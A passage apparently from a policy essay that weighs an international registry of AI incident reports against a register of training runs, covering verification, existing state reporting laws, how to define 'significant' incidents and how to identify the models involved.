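This registry would be much narrower than a register of training runs, and states could probably agree on it sooner. An incident report describes something that has already happened, so a developer does not have to reveal its plans. The office could also usually check the report against the victim's account of the same attack. California already requires some incident reports, and New York and Illinois will from 2027. Most large developers disclosed incidents in 2026 without an international duty to do so. Delaying publication would give victims time to repair their systems.

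The body would have to define "significant". A definition limited to successful attacks would leave out the attempt on the Canadian archive, while one that included every failed attempt might make the serious cases hard to find. Developers could still conceal incidents that no victim had noticed. Each report would have to name the model involved, so the office would need a standard way of identifying models. It might end up with a partial list of them, but that list would omit every model that had never caused an incident, however much compute its developer had used to train it.
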